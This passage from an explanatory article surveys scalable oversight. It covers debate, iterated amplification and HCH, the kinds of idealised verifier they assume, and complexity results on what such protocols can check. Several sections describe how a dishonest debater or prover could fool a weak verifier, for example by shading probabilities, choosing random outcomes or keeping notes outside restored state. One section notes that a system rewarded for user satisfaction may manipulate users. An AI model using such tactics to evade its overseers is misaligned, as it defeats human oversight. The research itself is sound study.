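# Idealised and bounded verifiers in debate, amplification and related methods of AI oversight

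## What debate and amplification ask of the person who checks

Debate and amplification are two proposed ways of training an AI system on tasks whose results people cannot check unaided. Researchers group both under scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on such tasks. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and each earns its reward by winning. In amplification, a person answers hard questions by handing parts of them to copies of an AI, and the AI then learns from the person's finished answers.

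Debate, amplification and related methods all need a verifier, the person or system that decides whether to accept an answer. The verifier is called the judge in debate and the overseer in amplification. Real verifiers are bounded. People have limited time, attention and knowledge, and they make mistakes. But the arguments for these methods often assume an idealised verifier with some property that no person has. Whether this matters depends on the property and on how the argument uses it.

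Training needs a verifier because it depends on a signal that marks some outputs as better than others. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal could come from. For Go, a program can count the score. For labelling images or driving, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour or judge it. The paper calls setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network "beyond human scale", because one person can neither do these jobs nor take in enough of them to judge how an agent is doing. Trainers could wait for results, but this is slow. A new transit system, for example, takes about ten years before its value is clear. Trainers therefore use a proxy, but optimising a proxy hard can go wrong. A system rewarded for users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate them into giving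 high ratings.

Some outputs are hard to check because they are long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a language model that drafts a legal contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so an expert would have to read the entire contract to produce a single training label. Other outputs are short enough to read but contain a flaw too subtle for the reader to notice. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe checking the facts in AI outputs as a safety problem that people already find challenging.

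Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate in 2018 with two colleagues at OpenAI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the leading AI companies all plan to use some version of scalable oversight, in which models help supervise themselves as they grow stronger. He added that no current method definitely works at scale.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the simplest form of the game in five steps:

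1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs instructions for step 4, for example to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing.

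"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob counters that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice can add nothing that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

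The game ends when a debater expects no further statement to help, whether or not the judge felt sure earlier. The judge may have forgotten about the passport and felt sure of Bob's answer after his opening, then felt sure it was wrong one statement later. The debaters follow one line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones, and in this line nobody compares beaches or prices. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on human judges, sketches another line through the same tree. One side says Bali is too hot, and the other replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The first side then says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but the second points out that it's January, and Bali wins again.

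A single line of argument can tell the judge about the whole tree of possible arguments because a strong debater who could have won by another route would have taken it. This reasoning assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater always uses the best move available. It also relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

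The judge's task looks modest, since it requires a preference between two places and enough sense to tell whether a two-week wait for a passport is short enough. But the judge must also be willing to apply rules that conflict with those of ordinary conversation. If Alice had answered Bob's opening with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", a friend would welcome the new idea, but a judge should give Bob the win, because Alice has dropped the answer she was defending and Bob's suggestion of Bali was enough to beat it.

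### One round of amplification

Amplification, unlike debate, has no opponent. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, a round starts with a question, such as which of two designs for a public transit system is better. The person picks a helpful subquestion, such as what each design would cost, and a copy of the model answers it. The person then picks another, perhaps which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the person weighs the subanswers and writes an answer to the original question. The model then trains on the question and final answer, so that it learns to produce in one step what the person and several copies of the model produced together.

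At the start the model answers at random and the person is in effect working alone. The model soon picks up the simple answers that the person can give without help. With those available, the person can handle slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and the model learns these in turn. If all goes well, the trained model approximates what an enormous team of copies of that person would have answered. (The imagined limit of such a team, a tree of copies of one person who can each consult further copies, has the name HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".)

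In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the person must be able to break a piece of the task into smaller parts. For example, defending a network might break into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. The person must also be able to do very small instances of the task unaided, such as telling whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

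The person can hand over some of this work too. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict the person's subquestions and final answers, and use it to generate most of the training data. No person took part in their experiments, which covered five toy problems such as finding the shortest path through a graph. A hand-written algorithm split the questions instead, and training called it between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. The experiments therefore test whether the training works given good decompositions, but not whether people can supply them.

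In the holiday question, a debate judge doesn't need to think of passports, because Alice has every reason to bring them up, whereas in amplification somebody has to think of asking about them. The person can delegate a broad subquestion ("what might go wrong with a trip to Bali?"), but no adversary gains by finding what was left out. Irving and colleagues count this as an apparent advantage of debate, which can still work when people cannot come up with the right subquestions. They add that the advantage disappears if a model trained adversarially to expose inconsistent answers asks the questions in amplification.

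### Terms from the theory of computation

Much of the formal case for these methods comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The field usually treats a procedure as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Doubling the input's length might then multiply the number of steps by four or eight, whereas in exponential time a single extra digit can double the number of steps.

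P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time procedure can answer. Whether a given number is prime is one of them.

NP is the class of questions where a "yes" has a short piece of supporting evidence, called a witness, that a polynomial-time procedure can check. One example is whether a conference can fit all its talks into the available rooms and hours without a clash. The witness is a schedule that works, which may be very hard to find but is quick to check.

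PSPACE is the class of questions that a procedure can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, counting the primes among all numbers of up to 100 binary digits means checking about 10³⁰ candidates, which is too many in practice. But the procedure needs little memory, because it can erase each candidate before checking the next, and the running total never takes up more than about 100 binary digits.

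Irving and colleagues match these classes to ways of using a person. They model the judge as a polynomial-time procedure *H* that takes a statement and returns yes or no. If the AI only imitates the judge's own answers to a question *q*, it computes *H*(*q*), which corresponds to P. If the AI proposes an answer *x* and the judge checks it, the question becomes whether some *x* exists with *H*(*q*, *x*) = yes, which corresponds to NP. For example, people who could never steer a robot through a backflip can recognise a good one. A two-statement debate adds an opponent, and the question becomes whether some *x* exists such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes for every reply *y*. In the holiday case, *x* is a destination that the judge still prefers whatever rival Bob names. Longer debates continue this alternation, and with optimal play and polynomially many statements they can decide any question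 in PSPACE.

A debate of this kind is related to the interactive proof, an idea from the 1980s. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. A good protocol is complete, meaning that the verifier usually accepts a true claim defended by an honest prover, and sound, meaning that the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does.

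Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a language model, as prover, claiming that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser, as verifier, picks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and checks it against the records. If there is a conflict anywhere, this check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*. That guarantee holds however cleverly the model argues, provided the model does not choose which requirement is checked. With 200 requirements the guaranteed chance is only 0.5%, but further random checks raise it.

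A contract is harder to fit into this framework than the organiser's claim about rooms and hours, because nobody can write a program that decides whether a clause says what the client meant. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore let the computation consult an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step without showing how it got the answer. Here the oracle stands for human judgement. It takes a clause and returns "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Chen and colleagues note that an oracle could also stand for an external database such as the web.

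### Four ways to idealise a verifier

"Ideal judge" can mean at least four things.

An idealised verifier can mean one with unlimited computation, who has the time and mental capacity to examine everything relevant. Such a verifier would read the whole contract and explore the whole tree of arguments about Bali.

An "idealised verifier" can mean one that carries out every check it is given without error. Zhang and colleagues point out that the verifier in a classical interactive proof is like this because it is an algorithm, whereas a person may make mistakes even on a prescribed check. The organiser in their example can easily compare two schedule entries but would find it harder to verify a long proof in a single pass.

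Perfect obedience is a further idealisation, in which the verifier decides only by the rules of the protocol. Joe Collman asks in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* whether a human judge would do so when the stakes are high. In Collman's example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice says 4. Bob ignores the question, describes a way to make the world much safer, and argues convincingly that rewarding this output would do the most good. A judge who cares about consequences might well choose Bob. Such a judge can answer the question but has decided that the instructions matter less than Bob's proposal.

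The last idealisation is authority, which means that the verifier's judgements count as correct by definition. In the contract example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that "correctness is defined by human judgement". Authority is easy to confuse with perfect execution, because both make the verdict always right. But a verifier with perfect execution is right because it never misses a fact that holds independently of its judgement, such as whether two talks share a room at ten o'clock. With authority there is no such fact, and the contract clause is acceptable because the verifier accepts it.

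A verifier can have one of these properties and lack another. The judge *H* in the analysis by Irving and colleagues can do only polynomially many steps of work but never makes an error in them. A novice at a Go tournament comes close to this combination, being unable to tell which moves were good but able to read off the final score. Conversely, a lawyer with a year to spend on one contract could still misread a comma. Collman's judge could have unlimited time, make no arithmetic errors and still be disobedient. Authority requires no special ability, since a court of last resort settles what a contract means in law even if its judges were tired and in a hurry. Nor does accuracy confer authority, since a computer that tests numbers for primality without error does not decide which numbers are prime.

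The statement that an argument "assumes an ideal judge" is therefore too vague to count for or against it. The ideal judge might only have to carry out tiny checks without error, or might be a person who could think for a thousand years.

### An ideal that checks and an ideal that defines

The ideal verifier also has different roles in different arguments. In some, it is the checker in the procedure, and its verdicts decide which debater wins or which answer the model learns from. In practice, a real person will do this checking, and where that person falls short of the ideal, training will reward different outputs from the ones the argument predicted.

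In others, the ideal only defines the right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* imagines someone who has learned to avoid their own biases, has access to all the world's knowledge and can think for as long as they like. One could define the right answer to a question as whatever this person would say, an idea the article links to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a comparable target for oversight, which is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI's reasons for its output. Such a definition can establish what it means for one transit design to be better than another without showing how a trainer with ordinary raters would find out which one is better.

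Checking an answer and defining what makes it good are harder to keep apart when actual people do them. Christiano and colleagues have no external measure of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how the person combines the subanswers, which usually involves both facts and value judgements. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that the decomposition can serve to "define the task". A person adding up the construction costs of a transit design is checking, and can get the sum wrong. But the same person is arguably defining what "better" means when they decide how much waiting to accept for a given saving, and it is much less clear what would count as a mistake there.

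The oracle of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has the same two roles. Its answers determine what is correct in their mathematics, but in the training procedure they describe, a human rater supplies the answer whenever the verifier consults the oracle. That rater may be tired and may have read the clause only once.

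## The view that a perfect but limited judge is a useful model

A judge can have too little time for a task, and can make mistakes in the time available. Much of the theory of debate models the shortage of time but not the mistakes. Irving and colleagues represent the human judge as *H*, a polynomial-time algorithm. They know that real judges are "fuzzy humans", and they use *H* to gain intuition about how far debate can extend the range of questions a judge can decide.

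The case for this model starts from the point that the judge has to be perfect only on small steps, because the debaters narrow their disagreement until it concerns one such step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. The argument narrows until both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice still denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has no idea what a functor is can see that its uniqueness follows from the statements Alice has accepted. Alice also can't go back and reject an earlier statement, because she has committed to where the first mistake is.

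At least one judge of this kind has already worked. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, became far stronger than any human player. The only judge in its training was the rules of the game, which always give the correct score.

The model also helps rule out bad protocols. If a protocol rewards wrong answers even when the judge never errs, there is little reason to try it with a judge who does. Researchers can run this test without knowing how often people make mistakes.

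### The PSPACE theorem and its proof

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many statements gives the right answer.

The proof extends the progression from P, for the judge alone, to NP, for a single statement by Alice. Each further statement adds another "for every" or "there is" to the question in turn. Any fixed number of statements gives one level of what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, the formula becomes

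∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = yes.

Alice can force a win exactly when this formula is true. Irving and colleagues rely on a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be put in this form. The standard argument repeatedly halves a computation. A program with 100 bits of memory has at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so if it ever stops, it stops within about 10³⁰ steps. Suppose Alice claims that it ends in "yes". She names the state it is in halfway through, and Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice then names the midpoint of that half, and so on. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge runs that step to see who is right. If Alice's original claim is true, she can name the real states, and whichever step Bob disputes will be correct. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, so Bob can keep picking a false half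 until the judge runs a false step.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, stresses in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) that the judge in this model sees one path and never learns why the answer is correct. Someone who knows that the debaters play optimally has reason, given the theorem, to trust the outcome, but still can't verify the answer. Hubinger notes that without the assumption of optimal play, debate reaches only NP.

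### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that seven of the numbers below 16 are prime, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to divide her seven between the two halves. She gives four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob disputes the upper half.
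2. Alice puts one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15. Bob disputes 12–15, which contains only 13.
3. Alice puts one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob disputes 14–15.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15.

The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but her figures have to add up to seven, so at every split at least one half contains a false count.

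Narrowing a range of 2⁴⁰ integers, about 1.1 trillion, to a single number takes 40 halvings, so the judge does 40 additions and one primality test. Testing every number, at one per second, would take about 35,000 years.

The debaters do the hard computation. Alice must know the right count for any range Bob might dispute, and Bob must know which half is wrong. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps for numbers up to *n* binary digits long. This is about a million steps for 40 digits and 10¹⁵ for 100. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computation.

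Halving also settles disputes about a long simulation if each step has only one possible result. When some steps are random, a dishonest Alice can pick the outcomes herself, so that every step looks plausible but the final result would almost never occur. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural protocol for this case.

### Are people above the threshold?

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only". They don't expect any practical learning algorithm to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that a judge's limits need not cap the abilities of the system the judge trains. From this they infer that, above some threshold of judge performance, only the strength of the AI models limits debate.

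"AI safety via debate" leaves open whether people are above the threshold of ability that a judge needs, and gives several reasons for doubt. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Since a debate follows only one path, a debater's reply may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. A debate might also run to 100 statements when the judge can only follow three at a time. In theory this is harmless, because debate can still solve any problem in PSPACE when the judge checks each short stretch in isolation, but people may make more mistakes this way. Some judgements also require weighing many kinds of evidence together. Repeatedly splitting a question in half works well when the considerations simply add up, as in counting primes, but perhaps not otherwise.

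Irving and colleagues suggest remedies such as taking majority votes among judges, giving better judges more weight, training judges, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. They say little harm is done if the debaters admit that a question is too hard for the judge, but "successful lies could be disastrous".

The theorem doesn't support the inference to a threshold. It covers only a judge whose error rate is zero, so it can't show where a threshold lies. Small error rates also compound. A judge who gets each check right 99% of the time, independently, has only about a two in three chance of getting all 41 checks in the large prime debate right.

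### Debaters with limited computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate limits the honest debater as well as the judge. The honest debater must be able to beat a dishonest opponent that has unlimited computation, while doing only polynomial work itself, not much more than the task requires.

They also bring human judgement into the task, a computation *M* of *T* steps, some of which consult the human-judgement oracle. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan, in plain language, is to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. The oracle judges whether a study has a clear flaw. The right output is by definition whatever the plan would produce if people made every such judgement. The debate is therefore about whether Alice carried out the plan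 in line with human judgement. It can't show that the plan was good, or that the raters can spot a flawed study.

The opponent matters more here than it did for the primes. Classical results show that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of any PSPACE claim, but the proofs use the exact code of the computation. Nobody has the code for human judgement, and the theorems fail once the computation can query an arbitrary black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make efficient checking possible again by having two provers compete.

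If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol is simple. Alice writes out all *T* steps, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. This takes at most one human judgement, even if the plan has a million steps.

But raters disagree with each other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also consider an oracle that answers each question "yes" with some fixed probability, drawn afresh each time. The protocol then goes as follows:

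1. At each step, Alice states the probability of a "yes".
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole part. The result, which neither controls, determines the outcome of the step according to Alice's stated probability.
3. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If he does, the verifier puts that one question to raters many times. Bob wins if the share of "yes" answers is too far from Alice's figure.
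5. If Bob never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step is the verdict.

For example, Alice might say that a rater would call a study flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the verifier asks the raters, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them call the study flawed. The shared random number in step 2 prevents Alice from choosing noise that favours her, which was the problem with simulations that involve chance.

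### The Lipschitz condition

Alice could still cheat by shading every probability slightly. Each change might be too small for the raters' answers to reveal, but over *T* steps they could reverse the result. The theorem therefore requires *M* to be *K*-Lipschitz, which limits how strongly its output reacts to such changes. If *O* is the real oracle and *O*′ is any other, then

|P(*M* outputs yes using *O*) − P(*M* outputs yes using *O*′)| < *K* × *D*,

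where *D* is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of "yes" on any single question.

A computation that asks one question and repeats the answer has a *K* of about 1, since moving the answer's probability by one percentage point moves the output's by one point. A computation that approves a contract only if all 1,000 of its clauses pass is much more sensitive. The contract is certain to pass if every clause is, but it passes only 37% of the time if each clause passes with probability 99.9%. Lowering each clause's probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers the contract's by 63 points, so *K* is above 630.

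This matters because Brown-Cohen and colleagues use contracts as their motivating example. A designer can reduce *K* to single digits by having the computation query many raters on each clause and take the majority answer, but this only works if raters clearly favour one answer on every clause.

### Twenty million judgements

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their main theorems as requiring only "a constant amount of human judgement". For the stochastic protocol, the constant is large. In step 4 the verifier draws

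*r* = 192 *d*² log 100

samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up and the logarithm is natural. With *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and *r* is about 19.9 million. At one minute per judgement and 2,000 working hours a year, settling one disputed step would take about 166 years of work. With *K* = 10 the number of judgements rises to about 2 billion.

These constants are loose. Replacing the inequality in the proof with a sharper standard one (Hoeffding's) reduces 19.9 million to 3.3 million with the same guarantee. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem by computer. They note that this version uses different constants, which readers should prefer if in doubt. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, its documentation, adds that the computer-checked version counts only oracle queries when measuring computation. Even with a tighter proof, the number would remain large, mainly because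 telling apart two nearly equal probabilities takes a great many samples.

"Constant" means that the number of judgements doesn't grow with *T* as long as *K* stays fixed, but the number can still be large. With the published constants, the protocol saves human judgements only on a plan that calls for more than 20 million of them. *K* also may not stay fixed. It can be as large as *T*, up to a constant factor, and since the number of judgements grows with *K*², the saving disappears once *K* reaches about √*T*.

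The guarantee is also modest. An honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when the right answer is "yes", and a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 when it is "no". That gap may be enough for a training signal, but reducing the error rate to 1% would require a majority vote over about 130 repetitions.

The debaters need to know their raters very well. In the proof, with *K* = 1, an honest Alice predicts the share of "yes" answers at every step to within 1/1200, less than a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may be more than AI systems can do. They also restrict the theorem to arguments that a person could in principle check from start to finish. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses arguments whose flaws an honest debater can't efficiently find.

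This model cannot represent raters who are wrong about some questions, because it defines the right answer as the one the raters give. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such raters as an open problem.

### How much of a debate the judge must read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's work differently, by the number of bits the judge has to read from the question and the debate. They call the smallest sufficient number a problem's "debate query complexity".

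The upper bound comes from expressing the problem as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit of size *s*, the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 43 bits for a trillion gates.

The same trick works on problems that have no small circuit. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the computation the judge would have done on it, and Bob points to a mistake in that computation. The judge only has to check one gate instead of doing a polynomial amount of work. The problems that debate can settle when the judge reads a logarithmic number of bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class than PSPACE that also allows a hint depending only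 on the question's length.

There is a matching lower bound. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each after seeing the previous ones, can reach at most about 2^*k* different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must therefore read at least log₂ *n* bits, and choosing positions at random saves at most three. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is about 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say verification requires reading around 20 bits "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem", but that is the lower bound, and the upper bound still grows slowly with the size of the circuit.

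This judge does very little work, but a single mistake can decide the debate. If Alice has lied and the judge misreads one digit of Bob's pointer, the judge will probably inspect a sound gate and declare Alice the winner. The gates also involve no human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many questions about human values such a debate would need, and what happens when the debaters' computation is limited.

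### Rewinding a single prover

Debate theorems also assume that one debater argues for the truth. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues object that this gives the verifier a powerful AI ally, when the main reason for oversight is that nobody knows which AI to trust. Their protocol uses a single prover, which may be dishonest.

The verifier instead controls the prover's machine. It can save the prover's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. The prover doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

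The prover first runs the computation and commits to a record of it, including an answer to each oracle query. The verifier then uses algebraic spot checks to confirm that these answers would lead to the claimed output. Finally, it compares a few randomly chosen answers with the oracle's.

A few checks are enough because Guan and colleagues consider only robust computations, as Chen and colleagues did in their earlier work on single-prover proofs that tolerate some wrong answers. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To defend a false output, the prover must therefore lie about more than that fraction. If ε is 0.3, six random checks miss every lie with probability below 1/6, and about 80 checks bring that probability below one in a trillion. If ε is 0.01, getting below one in a trillion takes about 2,800 checks.

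Guan and colleagues tested this with a small image classifier as the oracle. The classifier sees six pixels of a handwritten digit and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran it on up to 67 million six-pixel views of an image and took a majority vote. The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 oracle queries, depending on the size of the computation. At the largest size, this was 840,000 times fewer queries than direct evaluation needed. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

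The protocol guarantees that the classifier's outputs produce the claimed vote result, and this guarantee is just as strong even though the classifier gets four views in ten wrong. It does not guarantee that the winning digit is correct. The same would be true if the oracle were a person.

Guan and colleagues note that for a simple majority, a verifier could do as well without a prover by sampling a similar number of views. They also chose the 50 test images partly for their robustness. The contract that needs all 1,000 clauses to pass isn't robust, since one changed answer can make it fail, and the verifier would save almost no work. The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores, such as notes in an external file.

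One advantage is that the guarantee needs no cryptography and holds even against a prover with unlimited computation. Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight should rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions when AI is putting them under increasing scrutiny.

### What the theorems establish

Results like these establish what a protocol could do with a verifier who meets its conditions. They also make it possible to compare protocols, by giving each the same idealised judge and asking which problems optimal play would settle. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* does this for several methods, and Hubinger revised the ranking in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020):

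| Method | Problems it can settle under optimal play |
|---|---|
| Imitating the judge | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Amplification | EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination of independent copies | NEXP, where checking the evidence for a "yes" may take exponential time |
| Amplification with pointers to texts too long to read | R, every problem that some program is sure to settle eventually |

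The entries are lower bounds, and the ranking depends on details. Irving and colleagues had matched amplification to PSPACE because they let questions split only polynomially many levels deep, whereas Hubinger sets no such limit.

One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* doubts that the ranking supports any conclusion about safety. Most researchers believe that no machine can efficiently solve every problem in PSPACE. If they are right, nobody can build an optimal debater, and arguments about optimal debaters would not cover the systems people build. Another commenter replies that it's still useful to know what happens at the optimum, just as a proof that a learning algorithm would converge with unlimited data is some reason to trust it with less data. Doubly-efficient debate answers part of the objection, since its honest debaters need only polynomial work, but training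 still has to find their strategy.

A commenter in the same discussion also argues that complexity classes describe people poorly. The classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, whereas a person has a limited amount of effort to give. No person can multiply a trillion numbers, although the problem is in P, and people can solve small cases of problems that are hard in general. The stochastic theorem is an example of this mismatch, since the effort it requires never grows, but that doesn't help a trainer who can't supply that much effort even once.

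Negative results apply to people more readily than positive ones. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, includes the question of when oversight protocols are "provably impossible". One negative result is that no protocol with a single untrusted prover can efficiently verify every computation that consults a black box. This holds even for a verifier who never errs, so better raters would not help. A designer who wants to oversee one AI without an opponent has to restrict the tasks, as Guan and colleagues do with robustness.

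## The view that an ideal overseer defines the right answer

The debate theorems assume a judge who can carry out small checks without error. Supporters of amplification often use an ideal overseer only to define the right answer, so their argument doesn't depend on using the overseer in practice, which would be impossible. Training then has to produce a model whose answers come close to the overseer's.

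Defining the right answer by some overseer's judgment is hard to avoid. "Whatever a rater says after ten minutes" is also such a definition, but few people would want to rely on it when planning a transit system.

### Hugh and his copies

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Paul Christiano describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end, in a process called HCH.

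In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth points out that HCH is a family of processes, because one still has to choose the person and how long each copy may think. Time also has to stop for each copy while the copies below it work.

Suppose each copy has an hour, and the question is whether a city should build a tram line or bus lanes. With invented figures, the tree might look like this:

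1. Hugh asks two subquestions: how the costs compare over 30 years, and how the journey times compare.
2. The copy with the cost question asks what each design costs to build and what it costs to run.
3. One copy looks up similar projects and answers 300 million for the tram and 120 million for the buses. Another answers 10 million and 12 million a year. Neither consults anyone.
4. The cost copy adds these up to 600 million and 480 million, and reports that the tram costs 120 million more.
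5. On the other branch, one copy compares waiting times and another compares travel times. The copy above them reports that the tram saves three minutes a trip.
6. Hugh decides that three minutes a trip is worth 120 million, and answers "tram".

Seven copies have worked for at most an hour each, and only the one at the top has seen both the cost and the time saved. The definition makes Hugh's decision in step 6 correct, but it also makes his sum in step 4 correct, so if Hugh tends to add badly, his mistake becomes part of HCH's answer. HCH therefore has authority and, in total, enormous computation, but it doesn't execute perfectly.

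### Why Christiano proposed it

Christiano calls HCH the best way he knows to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". A phrase like "what Hugh would conclude on reflection" leaves open what kind of reflection and how much of it. HCH replaces the phrase with a procedure that can be stated in one sentence. But the original *Humans Consulting HCH*, from January 2016, describes it as "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors.

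His earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment* explains what such a definition is for. Let *J* be a function that answers questions, and let *R*[*J*] be the answers Hugh gives after a few days' work if he can call *J* whenever he likes. *R*[*J*] should be at least as good as *J*, since Hugh can always pass on what *J* told him. If

*J* = *R*[*J*],

further reflection changes nothing, and *J* gives Hugh's considered judgement. A machine that could compute *J* could ask it what the machine should do next.

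Chess shows why the answers might be good. When asked whether White can force a win, Hugh lists White's moves and asks copies of himself about each resulting position. He has to judge a position himself only when the game is over. If he handles repeated positions correctly, his considered judgement about chess is perfect, even if he plays badly. Most questions can't be divided this neatly, but Hugh can also ask how to approach a question, or have copies search a plan for flaws.

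Consultation can't give Hugh facts that he lacks and can't find out, such as the exact mass of Mars. The essay treats this as only a minor drawback, because when the machine asks what to do, Hugh can tell it to run an experiment.

### From the definition to something trainable

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, explicitly links HCH to training. He writes Amp(*M*) for a person answering questions with the help of a model *M*. Repeatedly training *M* to imitate Amp(*M*) leads, in the limit, to a model that matches HCH. Reaching that limit would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time, but the limit defines the goal of the training. In Hubinger's analysis, that goal is safe only if HCH is, which depends on which people are in the tree and what policy they follow. The usefulness of the result also depends on HCH. If some problems need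 a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, a perfect imitation of the tree won't solve them either.

With finitely many rounds of training, the target is a finite tree, though it can still be huge. If every round copied its target perfectly, the model would imitate Hugh alone after one round, Hugh with one level of helpers after two, and a tree of 100 levels after 100. With two subquestions per copy, that tree contains about 10³⁰ Hughs. Nobody has to run the whole tree, because each round needs only a person and a few calls to the current model. The trained model has to match the tree's answers, but Christiano and colleagues add that it discards the decomposition and may solve the task in a completely different way.

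Christiano lists three versions that someone could actually build:

- HCHᴾ is a prediction algorithm *P*'s prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- Max-HCHᴬ is what a reinforcement learning algorithm *A* outputs when it maximises the rating of a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ.
- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ is a market's prediction of what a person will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

HCHᴾ differs from *P*'s prediction of HCH. A trainer can give a person access to the current model and record their answers for *P* to learn from, but nobody has observed an answer from HCH itself. The original post makes the same point about ratings. A system that maximised the score HCH would give its output seems much more likely to act well than max-HCHᴬ, but nobody can supply those scores for training.

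These versions can't be more capable than the algorithm or market inside them. Christiano guesses that max-HCHᴬ can probably match its algorithm, but that the other two probably can't match theirs. He also sees a tension between capability and safety, because being more guarded about what the person accepts makes the system more likely to reflect their interests but less capable.

### Strong HCH

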